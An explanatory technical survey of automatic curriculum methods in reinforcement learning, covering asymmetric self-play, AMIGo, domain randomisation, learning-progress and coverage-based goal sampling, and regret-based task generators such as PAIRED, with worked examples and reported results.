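Asymmetric self-play needs no estimate of the success rate. In the version of Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, two policies named Alice and Bob take turns controlling the same agent. Alice acts for a while and stops. Bob must then undo what she did or, if the environment resets, repeat it. Their rewards are

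R_B = −γ · t_B

R_A = γ · max(0, t_B − t_A),

where t_A and t_B are the numbers of steps Alice and Bob take, and γ is a scaling constant. If Bob fails, t_B is the number of steps that Alice left him.

Suppose an episode lasts at most 80 steps and γ is 1. If Alice sets a task in 10 steps and Bob needs 25, she gets a reward of 15. If he fails, t_B is 70 and she gets 60. If the task takes her 30 steps and Bob fails, she gets only 50 − 30 = 20, and if it takes her 40 steps, she gets nothing. Alice does best with the quickest task that Bob cannot do, which is likely to be only just beyond his ability.

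The researchers compared this scheme with an Alice that acted at random. In a hallway with 25 positions, the random Alice helped Bob at first but later held him back because she never set long journeys. With the trained Alice, Bob learned about as fast as with a novelty bonus, which rewards visits to rarely seen positions. In a small maze with a light switch, a key and a door, the trained Alice at first touched nothing, then set tasks that involved one object, then two, then three. The random Alice never used more than one. In the strategy game StarCraft, where the agent had 200 steps to build as many marines as it could, self-play greatly sped up learning and led to a higher final score than the novelty bonus. A simulated swimming worm also learned to collect food sooner with self-play, but its final score was about the same as with one of the rival methods.

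Sukhbaatar and colleagues also worked out where the escalation would end in a simple world, with finitely many states and actions whose outcomes never vary. Once neither player could improve while the other stayed the same, Alice would earn no reward and Bob would move between any two states in the fewest possible steps. If Alice still earned a reward on some task, Bob would be slower at it than she was, and he could improve by taking the fastest route. If Bob were slow at a task that Alice never set, she could earn a reward by setting it and taking the fastest route herself.

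This argument describes an equilibrium but does not show that training reaches it. An early version of the Goal GAN paper suggested that the scheme was inherently unstable. Sukhbaatar and colleagues replied that the analysis relied on a sudden jump in Bob's policy, which they thought unlikely in practice.

*Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) scaled the game up to a simulated robot arm and a table of objects. Alice moves the objects for 100 steps, and Bob must recreate the result from the same starting arrangement, with each object within 4 cm and 0.2 radians of its target. Alice gets 1 point for a valid goal and 5 more if Bob fails, but loses 3 if she puts an object outside the permitted area. Bob gets 1 point for each object in place and 5 for completing the goal.

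This reward has no term for Alice's time and is highest on average when Bob always fails, so it does not favour medium difficulty. The goals stay within reach because Alice must achieve them herself, and she starts out as unskilled as Bob. Bob also learns to imitate her movements on the goals he failed. He learned to push, flip, lift and stack blocks this way, although none of the test tasks appeared in his training. Without the imitation, he could not solve any of them.

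Alice's goals got harder over training. In experiments with two blocks, Bob succeeded less often against later versions of Alice, while later versions of Bob did better against any given version of Alice. The setup limits how hard the goals can get, although Plappert and colleagues suggest that this dynamic could lead to "unbounded complexity". Alice sets at most five goals per episode, with 100 steps for each, or 250 in the larger experiments with up to ten objects. Once Bob can recreate every arrangement she can produce in that time, she earns the same 1 point for any valid goal, so her reward no longer favors harder ones.

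### AMIGo's rising bar

Alice can propose only what she has just done, and the environment must be reversible or able to reset. Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2020) avoid both restrictions in *Learning with AMIGo*. Their teacher network takes the starting layout as input and outputs a goal, without acting in the environment. They tested it in MiniGrid, small grid worlds with rooms, keys and locked doors, whose layout changes every episode. Each goal is a tile whose contents the student must change, for example by stepping on it, picking up a key or opening a door.

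The teacher earns 0.7 if the student reaches the goal in at least t* steps. It loses 0.3 if the student takes fewer steps or never gets there. If q is the probability that the student reaches a goal slowly enough, the teacher can expect

0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3.

This is highest when q is 1, so the ideal goal is one the student always reaches, but only with effort. In AMIGo, medium difficulty refers to how long a goal takes, not how often the student succeeds.

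The bar t* rises by one step whenever the student reaches ten goals in a row that each take more than t* steps. In one run on the hardest maze, the teacher first chose nearby tiles, then tiles in other rooms and behind doors, and finally tiles the student could reach only by moving obstacles. A fixed bar also led to harder goals in early experiments, but the researchers had to tune it for each environment.

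The scores below are average rewards on the main task of each environment, where the maximum is close to 1. RND and RIDE are curiosity methods. RND rewards unfamiliar states, and RIDE rewards actions with large effects.

| Environment | AMIGo | RND | RIDE | Asymmetric self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key corridor, medium | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Obstructed maze, medium | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |
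| Obstructed maze, medium-hard | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Key corridor, hard | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Key corridor, harder | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstructed maze, hard | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AMIGo has an advantage only in the hard environments, and it is unreliable there. Each figure is the average of five runs, and the standard deviations in the last three rows are between 0.34 and 0.45, so some runs did far better than others.

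In Campero and colleagues' method, the threshold t* never decreases, but it can stop rising. The student's reward falls with every step, so it learns to reach goals quickly. Once it reaches every tile in fewer than t* steps, it can no longer produce the ten slow successes in a row needed to raise t*. The maximum episode length also caps t*.

### Widening the conditions

Automatic domain randomisation keeps the goal the same and varies the conditions in which the agent must reach it. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a policy in simulation and ran it on a real robot hand. A simulator never matches reality exactly, so they trained the policy to cope with many values of gravity, friction, cube size and other properties.

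Each property has a lower and an upper limit, which start out equal. The algorithm sets one property to one of its limits, draws the others at random from their current ranges, and counts how many goals the simulated hand achieves. Once it has enough counts, it averages them. If the average is at or above a high threshold, the limit moves outwards by a fixed step. If the average is at or below a low threshold, the limit moves inwards. Otherwise the limit stays the same. By the end of training on the cube, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s² and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 cm.

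The fairest test used a simpler task, turning a block to a series of up to 50 orientations per trial. After equal training time, the policy trained with automatically widened ranges averaged 13.3 successes on the real robot hand, compared with 2.7 for the policy trained with manually set ranges. On the Rubik's cube, the best policy averaged 26.8 successful moves, compared with 1.8 for the policy with manually set ranges. The best policy also completed a full scramble, which takes 43 moves, in 2 of 10 trials. But it had trained for months at a larger scale, so its lead is not due to the widening alone.

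Starting with narrow ranges also helped. The researchers trained new policies from the start on ranges taken from several stages of the widening. These policies learned more slowly than the one that began with narrow ranges, and the wider the ranges, the more slowly they learned.

In this design, the scope of the task escalates. Akkaya and colleagues write that "every improvement in the model's performance results in an increase in randomization". When they ran the algorithm on the hand-tuned policies without letting them learn, the ranges widened for a while and then stopped. This comes close to the test for escalation described earlier, because it shows that continued widening depends on continued learning. The algorithm sets no final width, so the ranges grow until the policy stops improving. This must happen eventually because of physical limits, such as the size of cube the hand can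 hold.

A threshold rule can still fail if the designer's scale of difficulty is poor. Plappert and colleagues used the same kind of rule to run several hand-designed curricula on their block tasks. One gradually moved the targets farther from the blocks, and the arm learned only to push and flip a single block. Another slowly raised the share of lifting and stacking goals, and the arm learned nothing. Combining all the curricula still did not teach it to lift or stack. However, the arm had no Alice to imitate in these curricula, and self-play without imitation failed just as badly, so the comparison does not show that Alice chose better goals.

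### Seven rounds of a threshold rule

The previous section's model, in which the success rate at skill s and difficulty d is 1/(1 + exp(d − s)), shows how such a bar moves. Suppose d rises by 1 when the success rate is at least 70 percent and falls by 1 when it is at most 30 percent. The skill values below are made up for illustration.

| Round | Skill | Difficulty | Success rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
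| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 73% | up to 1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1 | 65% | none |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1 | 75% | up to 2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 62% | none |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 62% | none |
| 6 | 1.0 | 2 | 27% | down to 1 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 1 | 50% | none |

The bar rises in rounds 1 and 3 because practice has made the current level easy. In rounds 4 and 5 the agent has stopped improving, and the bar stays where it is even though the agent succeeds more often than it fails. The agent's gripper wears out before round 6, and the bar falls. If the agent's skill never changed again, the bar would stay at 1.

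The size of the step also matters. The success rate is 70 percent when skill exceeds difficulty by about 0.85, and 30 percent when difficulty exceeds skill by the same amount. A step of 1 moves an agent from the top of this range to a point inside it. A step of 2 would drop the agent from 70 percent to 24 percent, so the bar would immediately come back down, and it could keep rising and falling indefinitely without any change in skill.

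### Thresholds in a prompt

Some recent systems use a rule written in words. In *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*, Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) use a multimodal language model to choose tasks for a team of StarCraft units. The model receives a video of a recent battle, at most ten seconds long, along with the team's win rate and a list of past tasks. Its instructions are to raise the difficulty or change the map if the win rate is high (for example, above 70 percent), and to lower the difficulty or change the map if the win rate is too low (for example, below 30 percent).

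After a curriculum of 16 tasks, each team trained further on three maps that no curriculum had included. The table gives the final win rates, averaged over five runs.

| Battle | With video | Text only | Random tasks | No curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 marines against 11 | 53% | 51% | 49% | 40% |
| 3 stalkers against 4 zealots | 84% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots on each side | 76% | 21% | 59% | 16% |

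The text-only version received the same instructions and win rates but no video, and on these maps it did no better overall than choosing tasks at random. The thresholds therefore cannot explain the gains. In one run, it kept switching between a battle of three stalkers against five zealots, which the team lost, and easier battles that the team could survive by running away. The team never learned the coordination it needed for the harder battle.

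With video, the model sometimes did better by departing from its instructions. In one case the team had won no battles on a map, but the video showed it gaining an advantage in numbers before it lost. A rule based only on the win rate would have changed the task, but the model kept it, and the win rate rose to about 80 percent.

The difficulty scale was unreliable too. The game's designers tuned its ten levels for human players, and on the three test maps Pantè and colleagues found level 5 harder for their agents than level 7. An instruction to raise the level can therefore make the task easier. Escalation in this system is also limited to the 120 combinations of 12 maps and 10 levels.

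### Goals decided by chance

A well-known problem with choosing goals of medium difficulty is that some of them cannot be learned. Suppose one of a robot arm's goals is for a tossed coin to land heads, but the arm cannot influence the toss. Its success rate stays at one half no matter how many times it tries, so the goal always appears to be of medium difficulty.

Such goals gradually take up a larger share of practice. Suppose the band holds 100 goals, 5 of which depend on a coin toss, and the sampler draws evenly from them. The coin tosses at first take up 5 percent of practice. Once the arm has mastered 80 of the other goals, 20 remain in the band and the coin tosses take up 25 percent. When it has mastered all 95, it practises only coin tosses. By the formula 2np(1 − p), these tosses also cause the largest possible changes to the policy. But the arm's actions don't affect the result,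 so the changes point in random directions and tend to cancel out.

Florensa and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that if an agent can reach a goal at all, some policy reaches it reliably. They consider this assumption reasonable for practical robotics and call it key to their method, because the method trains on every goal until the agent reaches it consistently.

If luck limits the win rate on some level to 50 percent, an agent that must win 70 percent of the time to advance will never get past it. Automatic domain randomisation is less affected, because a stuck limit holds back only one property of the environment, and the ranges of the others can keep widening.

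In self-play, Alice could shake a die in a sealed cup and make the result Bob's goal. If Bob gets one shake, he matches it one time in six. Under the robotic version's rewards, Alice could earn about 5.2 points per goal on average this way forever, compared with 1 point for any goal Bob has mastered. The proof that her reward falls to zero assumes that actions have fixed outcomes, so it does not apply here.

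At first, AMIGo's teacher has some protection against choosing goals that are reached by luck. Suppose a door opens by itself late in half of all episodes. Choosing that door as the goal earns the teacher 0.2 on average, less than the 0.7 from a goal that the student reaches reliably but slowly. Once the student reaches every other goal quickly, though, each of those goals gives the teacher a reward of −0.3, and the door becomes its best choice. The difficulty threshold, which rises after ten successes in a row and never falls, could then rise through luck alone. At even odds, ten successes in a row take about 2,000 attempts on average.

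A goal that the agent has half learned can have the same success rate as a goal decided by chance. Practice raises the rate only for the first, which is the reason to reward learning progress instead of a medium success rate. In the ant experiments, where no goal was decided by chance, Florensa and colleagues found that choosing goals by learning progress worked about as well as choosing them from their band of success rates, though measuring progress took extra attempts.

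## Choosing goals by learning progress or novelty

A sampler can measure learning progress, the change in competence at a goal over recent practice, to distinguish half-learned goals from those whose outcome is random. Novelty rules favour goals the agent has rarely reached, regardless of competence. Both kinds of rule can lead an agent to harder goals, but if the goal space is finite, both can reach a point where they no longer favour any goal over the others.

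### From better predictions to better skills

Learning progress was first used as a reward in systems that learn to predict their environment. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes a system with one module that predicts the environment's next state and another that estimates how reliable those predictions are. Schmidhuber's earlier design rewarded wrong predictions so that the system would explore what it could not yet predict. But predictions about random parts of the environment stay wrong, so the system kept being rewarded for visiting them. The new design rewarded the change in reliability, which is close to zero both for what the system already predicts well and for what is unpredictable. In a test environment with 100 states, some of them random, the prediction error on the learnable part fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration.

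In *The Playground Experiment*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues tested a related mechanism on a real robot. They report that the robot's activities became more complex without anyone designing the sequence.

Baranes and Oudeyer moved the idea from predictions to goals in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (2013). Their algorithm divides the goal space into regions and records how well each recent attempt went. An attempt scores 0 if the arm reaches the goal. Otherwise the score is minus the remaining distance, as a share of the starting distance, with a minimum of −1. The interest of a region, over its last ζ attempts, is

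interest = |sum of older half − sum of newer half| / ζ.

If an arm averaged −0.6 over ten attempts in a region and −0.2 over the next ten, the region's interest is |−6 + 2| / 20 = 0.2. About 70 percent of the time, the algorithm picks a region at random, with higher-interest regions more likely to be picked, and then picks a random goal inside it. It draws most other goals from anywhere in the space. When a region has collected enough attempts, the algorithm splits it at the place that best separates high interest from low.

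Baranes and Oudeyer tried this on a simulated arm with 15 joints, which could reach less than a ninth of the rectangle its goals came from. Inside the reachable area, the goals first clustered around the arm's resting position. As competence there levelled off, interest fell and the goals spread outwards, so they escalated without any rule based on difficulty.

For a while early in training, the arm aimed almost entirely at places it could not reach, because the formula used an absolute value and falling scores therefore counted as interest. The first splits were rough and left slivers of reachable space inside large unreachable regions. These regions began with good scores, which fell as failures accumulated. The extra attempts did help the algorithm find the boundary of what the arm could reach.

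The method also needs a goal space that is not too large. When the space was 100 times the reachable area, the method was the only one of four that learned efficiently. At 400 and 900 times, it did worse than making random joint movements. Baranes and Oudeyer concluded that a person still had to set at least rough limits on the goals.

### Sampling in proportion to progress

Choosing where to practise is an example of a bandit problem, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options whose payoffs it has to estimate. Here the payoff is progress, and it changes as the agent learns. In the version of Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, the options are kinds of goal for a simulated arm: reaching a point, pushing a cube, placing a cube at a point in space, and stacking one cube on another. The agent spends a tenth of its episodes testing itself. Its competence C at one kind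 of goal is its success rate over the last l tests, and its progress after n tests is

LP(n) = C(n) − C(n − l).

With N kinds of goal, it picks kind i with probability

p(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) · |LP(i)| / Σ|LP(j)|,

where ε is the share of choices made at random. Suppose ε is 0.4 and the absolute progress is 0.02 for reaching, 0.30 for pushing, 0.08 for placing and 0 for stacking. The probabilities are then 13, 55, 22 and 10 percent. Stacking still gets some practice, so the agent can notice if it becomes learnable.

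In one run, the arm mastered reaching within about 10,000 episodes and made little progress on placing or stacking before about 35,000. Around 80,000 episodes, it began to fail at placing, which it had already learned. Neural networks often lose one skill while training on others. The decline raised the absolute progress on placing, so the agent went back to practising it.

Colas and colleagues tested this recovery by shifting the agent's perception of one cube partway through training. Agents that followed progress regained 95 percent of their earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for agents that chose kinds of goal at random. Following progress also helped when the researchers added impossible kinds of goal, such as pushing a cube that was out of reach, and its advantage over random choice grew as they added more, up to seven.

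A robot's training conditions often vary continuously. For this case, Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019) introduced an algorithm called ALP-GMM in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*. It trains a simulated two-legged walker on tracks that vary in obstacle height and spacing. After each attempt, the algorithm measures progress as the absolute difference between the reward on that track and the reward on the most similar earlier track. It then fits a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to the last 250 tracks and their progress values. To choose the next track, it picks a cluster with probability proportional to the cluster's average progress and draws a track from it. A fifth of the tracks are instead chosen at random.

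The table shows the percentage of test tracks that the standard walker mastered, averaged over 32 runs. RIAC is an adapted version of the older region-splitting method. Raising the maximum height adds tracks that no walker can cross.

| Maximum obstacle height in training | ALP-GMM | RIAC | Random tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.6 | 32.1 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 38.6 | 23.2 | 17.4 |
| 5 | 34.3 | 20.5 | 12.6 |

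Portelas and colleagues also built a curriculum by hand, with a window of tracks that moved towards harder settings whenever the walker's average reward passed a threshold. On a harder set of tracks with twelve settings, a four-legged walker mastered 80 percent with ALP-GMM and 68 percent with the hand-made curriculum. The researchers attribute such shortfalls to the walker forgetting easier tracks after the window reached the hardest ones and stayed there. A rule that follows absolute progress can return to easier goals, so its targets don't rise as steadily.

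Choosing tracks by learning progress did not always work best. Most tracks were impossible for a walker with short legs. There, the hand-made curriculum scored over 20 percent, compared with 14.9 percent for the progress-based method, because the hand-made curriculum started on tracks known to be easy. On the simpler tracks, the four-legged walker mastered nearly everything even when they were chosen at random.

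### Predicting progress on goals in words

All these estimates need repeated attempts at the same goal or at similar ones. This takes many episodes when goals are sentences, since even one attempt at each of 25,000 sentences takes 25,000 episodes. Similar goals are also hard to identify, because most sentences have no obvious neighbours on a numerical scale.

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, train a language model to predict its own success rate from the text of a goal. They keep older copies of the predictor, and the estimated progress on goal g is

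|C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|,

the difference between what the current copy and an older copy predict. Practice on one goal also changes the predictions for goals with similar meanings, so the system can estimate progress on a goal it has never tried.

The test environment, Little-Zoo, is a text world in which the agent picks up objects and combines them. The agent needs water to grow a plant, a plant to grow a herbivore, and a herbivore to grow a carnivore. A goal pairs an instruction with a set of available objects, so growing a lion is impossible if the scene contains no water. Of the 25,000 goals, 80 percent are impossible and 0.1 percent, or about 25, involve growing a carnivore. An agent that chose goals uniformly at random would practise a carnivore goal on average once in a thousand episodes.

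After 500,000 episodes, MAGELLAN was the only method without human-made goal categories whose agent reached at least 90 percent success on all four types of possible goal. A method that was given the categories, including one for impossible goals, learned faster. On goals outside the training set, MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately and 0.09 for the one with categories. MAGELLAN's predictions were least accurate on carnivore goals, the hardest type and the last to be learned, where the error was 0.30.

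MAGELLAN chooses goals from a list and does not invent new ones. Its agent progresses from grasping objects to growing carnivores, after which the list contains no harder goals. The language model was small, with 248 million parameters, and Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising the results to real-world settings.

*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) trains agents that adapt to a task over several attempts, and suggests measuring learning progress by how well they perform after adapting. An agent's first attempt may be no better than it was earlier in training, even though the agent now learns the task much faster. The paper leaves this measure for future work.

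### A limit on total progress

If competence cannot exceed 100 percent, an agent with a fixed list of goals can only improve so much. The following derivation is original and does not come from the papers above. Let there be N goals, and let cᵢ(t), between 0 and 1, be the competence at goal i after round t. The signed progress in one round is cᵢ(t + 1) − cᵢ(t), which is negative when the agent gets worse. Summed over T rounds, the intermediate values cancel, and the total for all goals is

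Σ [cᵢ(T) − cᵢ(0)] ≤ N.

With four goals and starting competences of 0.4, 0, 0 and 0, the total can never exceed 3.6, however long training lasts.

This is the same cancellation as in the homeostatic reward. If the drive is defined as the total shortfall in competence, Σ(1 − cᵢ), each round's signed progress equals the fall in drive. An agent rewarded for signed progress is therefore a homeostatic agent with a set-point of 1 for every skill, and its net reward cannot exceed the starting drive of 3.6. Forgetting raises the drive as a draining battery would, and relearning a lost skill only restores the reward lost by forgetting it.

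A fixed list also limits escalation, because the targets can rise only as far as its hardest goal.

Measuring progress over overlapping windows loosens the bound but keeps it finite. In the formula from CURIOUS, each change in competence appears in l successive measurements, so the sum for one goal can reach l, and the total over all N goals is at most l · N.

An agent can keep acting when its learning progress stops. In CURIOUS and MAGELLAN, progress affects which goals the agent practises, but the agent still receives its ordinary reward for reaching them. When progress is zero on every goal, the sampler chooses goals at random. This can happen long before the agent has learned everything. In one of Gaven and colleagues' experiments, the agent had mastered grasping and growing plants and showed no progress on any goal, although it still could not grow animals. It needed random attempts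 to find the next thing it could learn.

### Where the limit fails

The bound depends on subtracting losses of competence from gains, but most of the algorithms above add them. Suppose a small network can hold only one of two skills, so learning either one erases the other. Each switch raises one competence from 0 to 1 and lowers the other from 1 to 0, so the signed progress is 0 but the absolute progress is 2. After 50 switches the absolute total is 100, and it can keep growing without limit.

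This loop doesn't make the goals harder, because the agent keeps relearning the same two skills. It may even be useful in a goal sampler, since a robot meant to keep all its skills has to relearn the ones it loses. The flaw would be more serious if the policy itself received absolute progress as its reward. An agent that could predict its own forgetting might then earn more reward by letting a skill decay and relearning it.

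Signed progress has a similar loophole if the system doesn't record every loss. Suppose it measures competence at the start and end of each practice session and counts only the difference. If a skill decays between sessions, the system counts a gain each time the agent relearns it but never counts the loss.

Chance produces absolute progress too. If a goal depends on a coin toss, two batches of 50 attempts will rarely have exactly the same success rate, and the average absolute difference is about 0.08. A mastered goal shows no difference. As the agent masters everything else, the coin-toss goal takes up a growing share of the practice allocated by progress, just as it did under the medium-difficulty rules. Halving this false progress takes four times as many attempts per batch.

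Portelas and colleagues criticise medium-difficulty rules for this weakness, but their own estimate of learning progress has it too, because it compares single attempts. If luck alone decided whether a track gave a high or a low reward, half of all comparisons would show the full gap between the two. Their experiments added impossible tracks, on which the walker always fails, but no tracks where the outcome depended purely on luck.

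In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) correct for chance with a second network. The agent learns to predict its environment, and the second network learns how much prediction error will remain however long training lasts. The reward is the current error minus this estimate. In a post, Bhaskara (2026) describes a test on a 30 × 30 grid with one predictable half and one random half. Late in training, the agent spent about 70 percent of its steps in the predictable half, compared with about 95 percent for an agent that knew the true noise level and none for an agent rewarded with the raw error. A goal sampler could make a similar correction by subtracting the progress that luck alone would produce.

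Bhaskara and Wang's derivation also covers the case where the list grows. It starts from the total fall in prediction error over everything the agent has experienced. Without discounting, most terms cancel, and each experience contributes the error when the agent had it minus the error at the end of training. New experiences keep adding terms, so the starting error does not limit the total.

New goals also raise the limit on signed progress in competence. If the list grows from 100 goals to 200, the limit rises from 100 to 200, and if the list never stops growing, there may be no limit. But a new goal adds only as much as the agent has left to learn about it. An agent that can already wash apples may wash carrots with 90 percent success on the first day, which leaves only 0.1 to gain. Even an endless series of new goals could have a finite total, for instance if each one left half as much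 to learn as the one before. To sustain progress, the new goals must include enough that the agent cannot yet do.

### Preferring rare goals

Coverage rules are designed to spread an agent's experience over its goal space. In *Skew-Fit* (2019), Vitchyr Pong and colleagues fit a model to the states the agent has visited, giving extra weight to rare ones, and draw the next goals from that model. If a kind of state makes up a share p of past visits, its share after reweighting is proportional to p^(1+α), where α is between −1 and 0.

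Suppose 90 percent of a robot arm's pushes have ended near the box's starting point, 9 percent at a middle distance and 1 percent far away. With α = −0.5, each distance's share of new goals is proportional to the square root of its old share, which gives 70, 22 and 7 percent. If the arm reaches the goals it draws, applying the rule again gives 53, 30 and 17 percent. Further repetitions bring the shares closer to a third each.

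Silviu Pitis and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, take a more direct route. Their agent looks through goals it has already achieved and pursues one from the region where its past achievements are thinnest. The aim is to raise the entropy of those achievements,

H = −Σ p · log₂ p,

which measures how evenly they are spread. For N possible goals, entropy is highest when all are equally common, and its value is then log₂ N bits.

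Both rules can cause escalation. The far edge of the table is hard to reach, so it is rare in the arm's records, and a first success there makes it available as a goal. Practice at the edge leads to accidental pushes slightly beyond it, and these become the next rare goals. If the arm's skill stopped improving, its goals would stop moving outward.

Once the agent has covered a finite space evenly, no goal is rarer than any other, and the coverage rule keeps drawing goals evenly forever. In an infinite space, some regions are always less visited than others. A finite space can also be too large to cover in practice, especially if goals are images. In *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) give the example of the colour of the sky, which changes the image but which the agent cannot control. A coverage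 rule may treat each new shade as unexplored.

Novelty rewards differ in whether their total is bounded. An agent that gets 1 point for its first visit to each of N places can collect at most N points. A common alternative gives 1/√n points for the nth visit to a place. This reward shrinks towards zero, but its sum has no limit. With 100 places and 100 visits to each, the last visit to each place adds only 0.1 point, yet the total is already about 1,860.

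### The link to empowerment

Spreading goals widely is of little use if the agent ignores them. An arm could draw its targets evenly from the whole table and leave the box where it is every time. Mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, captures both requirements. If Z is the goal the agent pursues and S is the state it ends in,

I(Z, S) = H(Z) − H(Z|S).

The first term is the variety of the goals, and the second is how uncertain someone who sees only the result would be about which goal the agent was pursuing.

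With four equally likely target spots, H(Z) is 2 bits. If the arm always hits its target, the result identifies the goal, so H(Z|S) is 0 and the mutual information, H(Z) − H(Z|S), is 2 bits. If the box never moves, the result gives no information about the goal, and the mutual information is 0. If the arm hits the right spot half the time and otherwise lands on one of the other three at random, the mutual information is only about 0.2 bits. Coverage rules raise H(Z), and ordinary training on the goals lowers H(Z|S).

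Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a closely related measure, empowerment, in 2005. It is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and the resulting states, over all ways of choosing the actions. Replacing single actions with goal-directed policies gives the formula above. In this sense, an agent that learns to reach many distinct goals reliably is learning to use its influence over its surroundings.

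With N goals, the mutual information cannot exceed log₂ N. If the designer rewards increases in mutual information, the agent's undiscounted rewards cancel as before and add up to at most log₂ N, so they eventually run out. If the designer instead rewards the current level at every step, an arm that has mastered four spots earns 2 bits per step forever. It can still earn more by extending its control, because each doubling of the number of outcomes it can reliably produce adds another bit per step.

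### Goals built from known words

The agents above choose goals from a space that someone else defined. An agent that describes its goals in language can extend that space by recombining words. Cédric Colas, Tristan Karch and colleagues built such an agent, IMAGINE, in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2020). A simulated partner describes what the agent just did, for example that it grasped a red object. The agent stores these descriptions as goals and learns to judge whether a description is true of a scene. It then finds words that appear in the same position in otherwise identical sentences, and swaps them in other sentences to make new goals.

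An agent that knows "pick up the apple", "pick up the carrot" and "wash the apple" can form "wash the carrot", a goal nobody has described to it, because the first two sentences suggest that "apple" and "carrot" are interchangeable. Teodorescu and colleagues note that this recombination is useful if skills transfer between similar goals, as they do for picking up an apple and a carrot in the same kitchen.

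An imagined goal also needs a working achievement function. The agent can write "wash the carrot" without having seen a clean carrot, and it then has to judge success by generalising from washed apples. If it generalises badly, it may reward itself for a carrot that is still dirty or fail to recognise a clean one. The goal may also be impossible. In Little-Zoo, where goals combine instructions with objects, most combinations are impossible, and the agent has to learn which ones by trying them.

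With a fixed vocabulary and a fixed sentence pattern, the goal space grows but remains finite. Three verbs, five colours and ten nouns make 150 goals of the form "grasp the red cup", and an eleventh noun would add 15 more. Once the agent has formed every combination, recombination produces no new goals, and the limit on signed progress applies again with N equal to the final number of goals.

The limit disappears if sentences can get longer. Teodorescu and colleagues suggest that an agent that has achieved one goal could imagine another to pursue from there. Chains of two goals from the 150 give 22,500 possibilities, chains of three give over three million, and chains of any length give infinitely many. If the agent lengthens its chains only after mastering the shorter ones, its own success makes its goals harder. Teodorescu and colleagues expect an agent's curriculum to run until it has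 mastered all achievable skills. The language would not limit how long a chain the agent could complete, but episode length, memory and the agent's ability to check the result would.

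## Task generators driven by regret, rivalry and evolution

The simplest reward for a separate task generator is the learner's failure, but this reward works badly on its own. Suppose the generator can place a robot arm's target anywhere in a room and earns a point for every miss. Targets beyond the arm's reach earn a point every time, while targets at the edge of its skill earn one only some of the time, so the generator soon chooses only unreachable targets and the arm learns nothing.

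Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of opponent, called a minimax adversary, in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. When it built mazes, it walled off the goal. When it pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot, the researchers had to cap its force. They raised the cap over 300 training iterations, and once the adversary reached full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

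In asymmetric self-play, Alice cannot set an impossible task because she has to complete it first. Regret gives similar protection against impossible tasks when the generator designs the environment but doesn't act in it.

### A generator with two solvers

Regret is the gap between the best achievable score on a task and the learner's score. It is zero on an impossible task, where no policy can beat the learner's score, and on a task the learner has mastered. A generator rewarded for the learner's regret therefore gains nothing by proposing either kind of task.

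The best achievable score is usually unknown, however. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second solver. The protagonist is the agent they want to train, and the antagonist attempts the same tasks. If U is the score on a task, the estimate is

regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist).

The generator and the antagonist both receive this number as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. In practice, each solver makes several attempts, and the method subtracts the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best.

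In the made-up scores below, a solver scores 0 for failing and loses 0.01 points for every step it takes to succeed.

| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 steps, both solve it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 10 steps, only the antagonist solves it | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 40 steps, only the antagonist solves it | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The generator gets the highest reward for the shortest maze that the protagonist cannot solve. Once the protagonist learns to solve that maze, the regret for it disappears and longer mazes yield more reward, so the tasks get harder as the protagonist improves.

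In Dennis and colleagues' experiments, the shortest path to the goal grew longer over training in the mazes PAIRED generated, but not in random mazes or those from the minimax adversary. The researchers then tested the agents on mazes designed by people. In one, Labyrinth, PAIRED's agents reached the goal in 40 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for the minimax adversary's agents and none for those trained on random mazes. In another, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18 percent of trials and the others in none.

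The antagonist's skill limits the regret estimate. If a maze is solvable but both solvers fail, its estimated regret is zero, so the generator gets no reward for proposing it.

### The guarantee at equilibrium

Dennis and colleagues proved that the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium and one further condition holds. A minimax-regret policy keeps regret on its worst task as low as any policy can achieve. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing its own policy alone. The further condition is that the generator and the antagonist cannot do better by changing their policies together. Those two can then count as a single player whose gains are exactly the protagonist's losses, so the standard theorem for such games applies.

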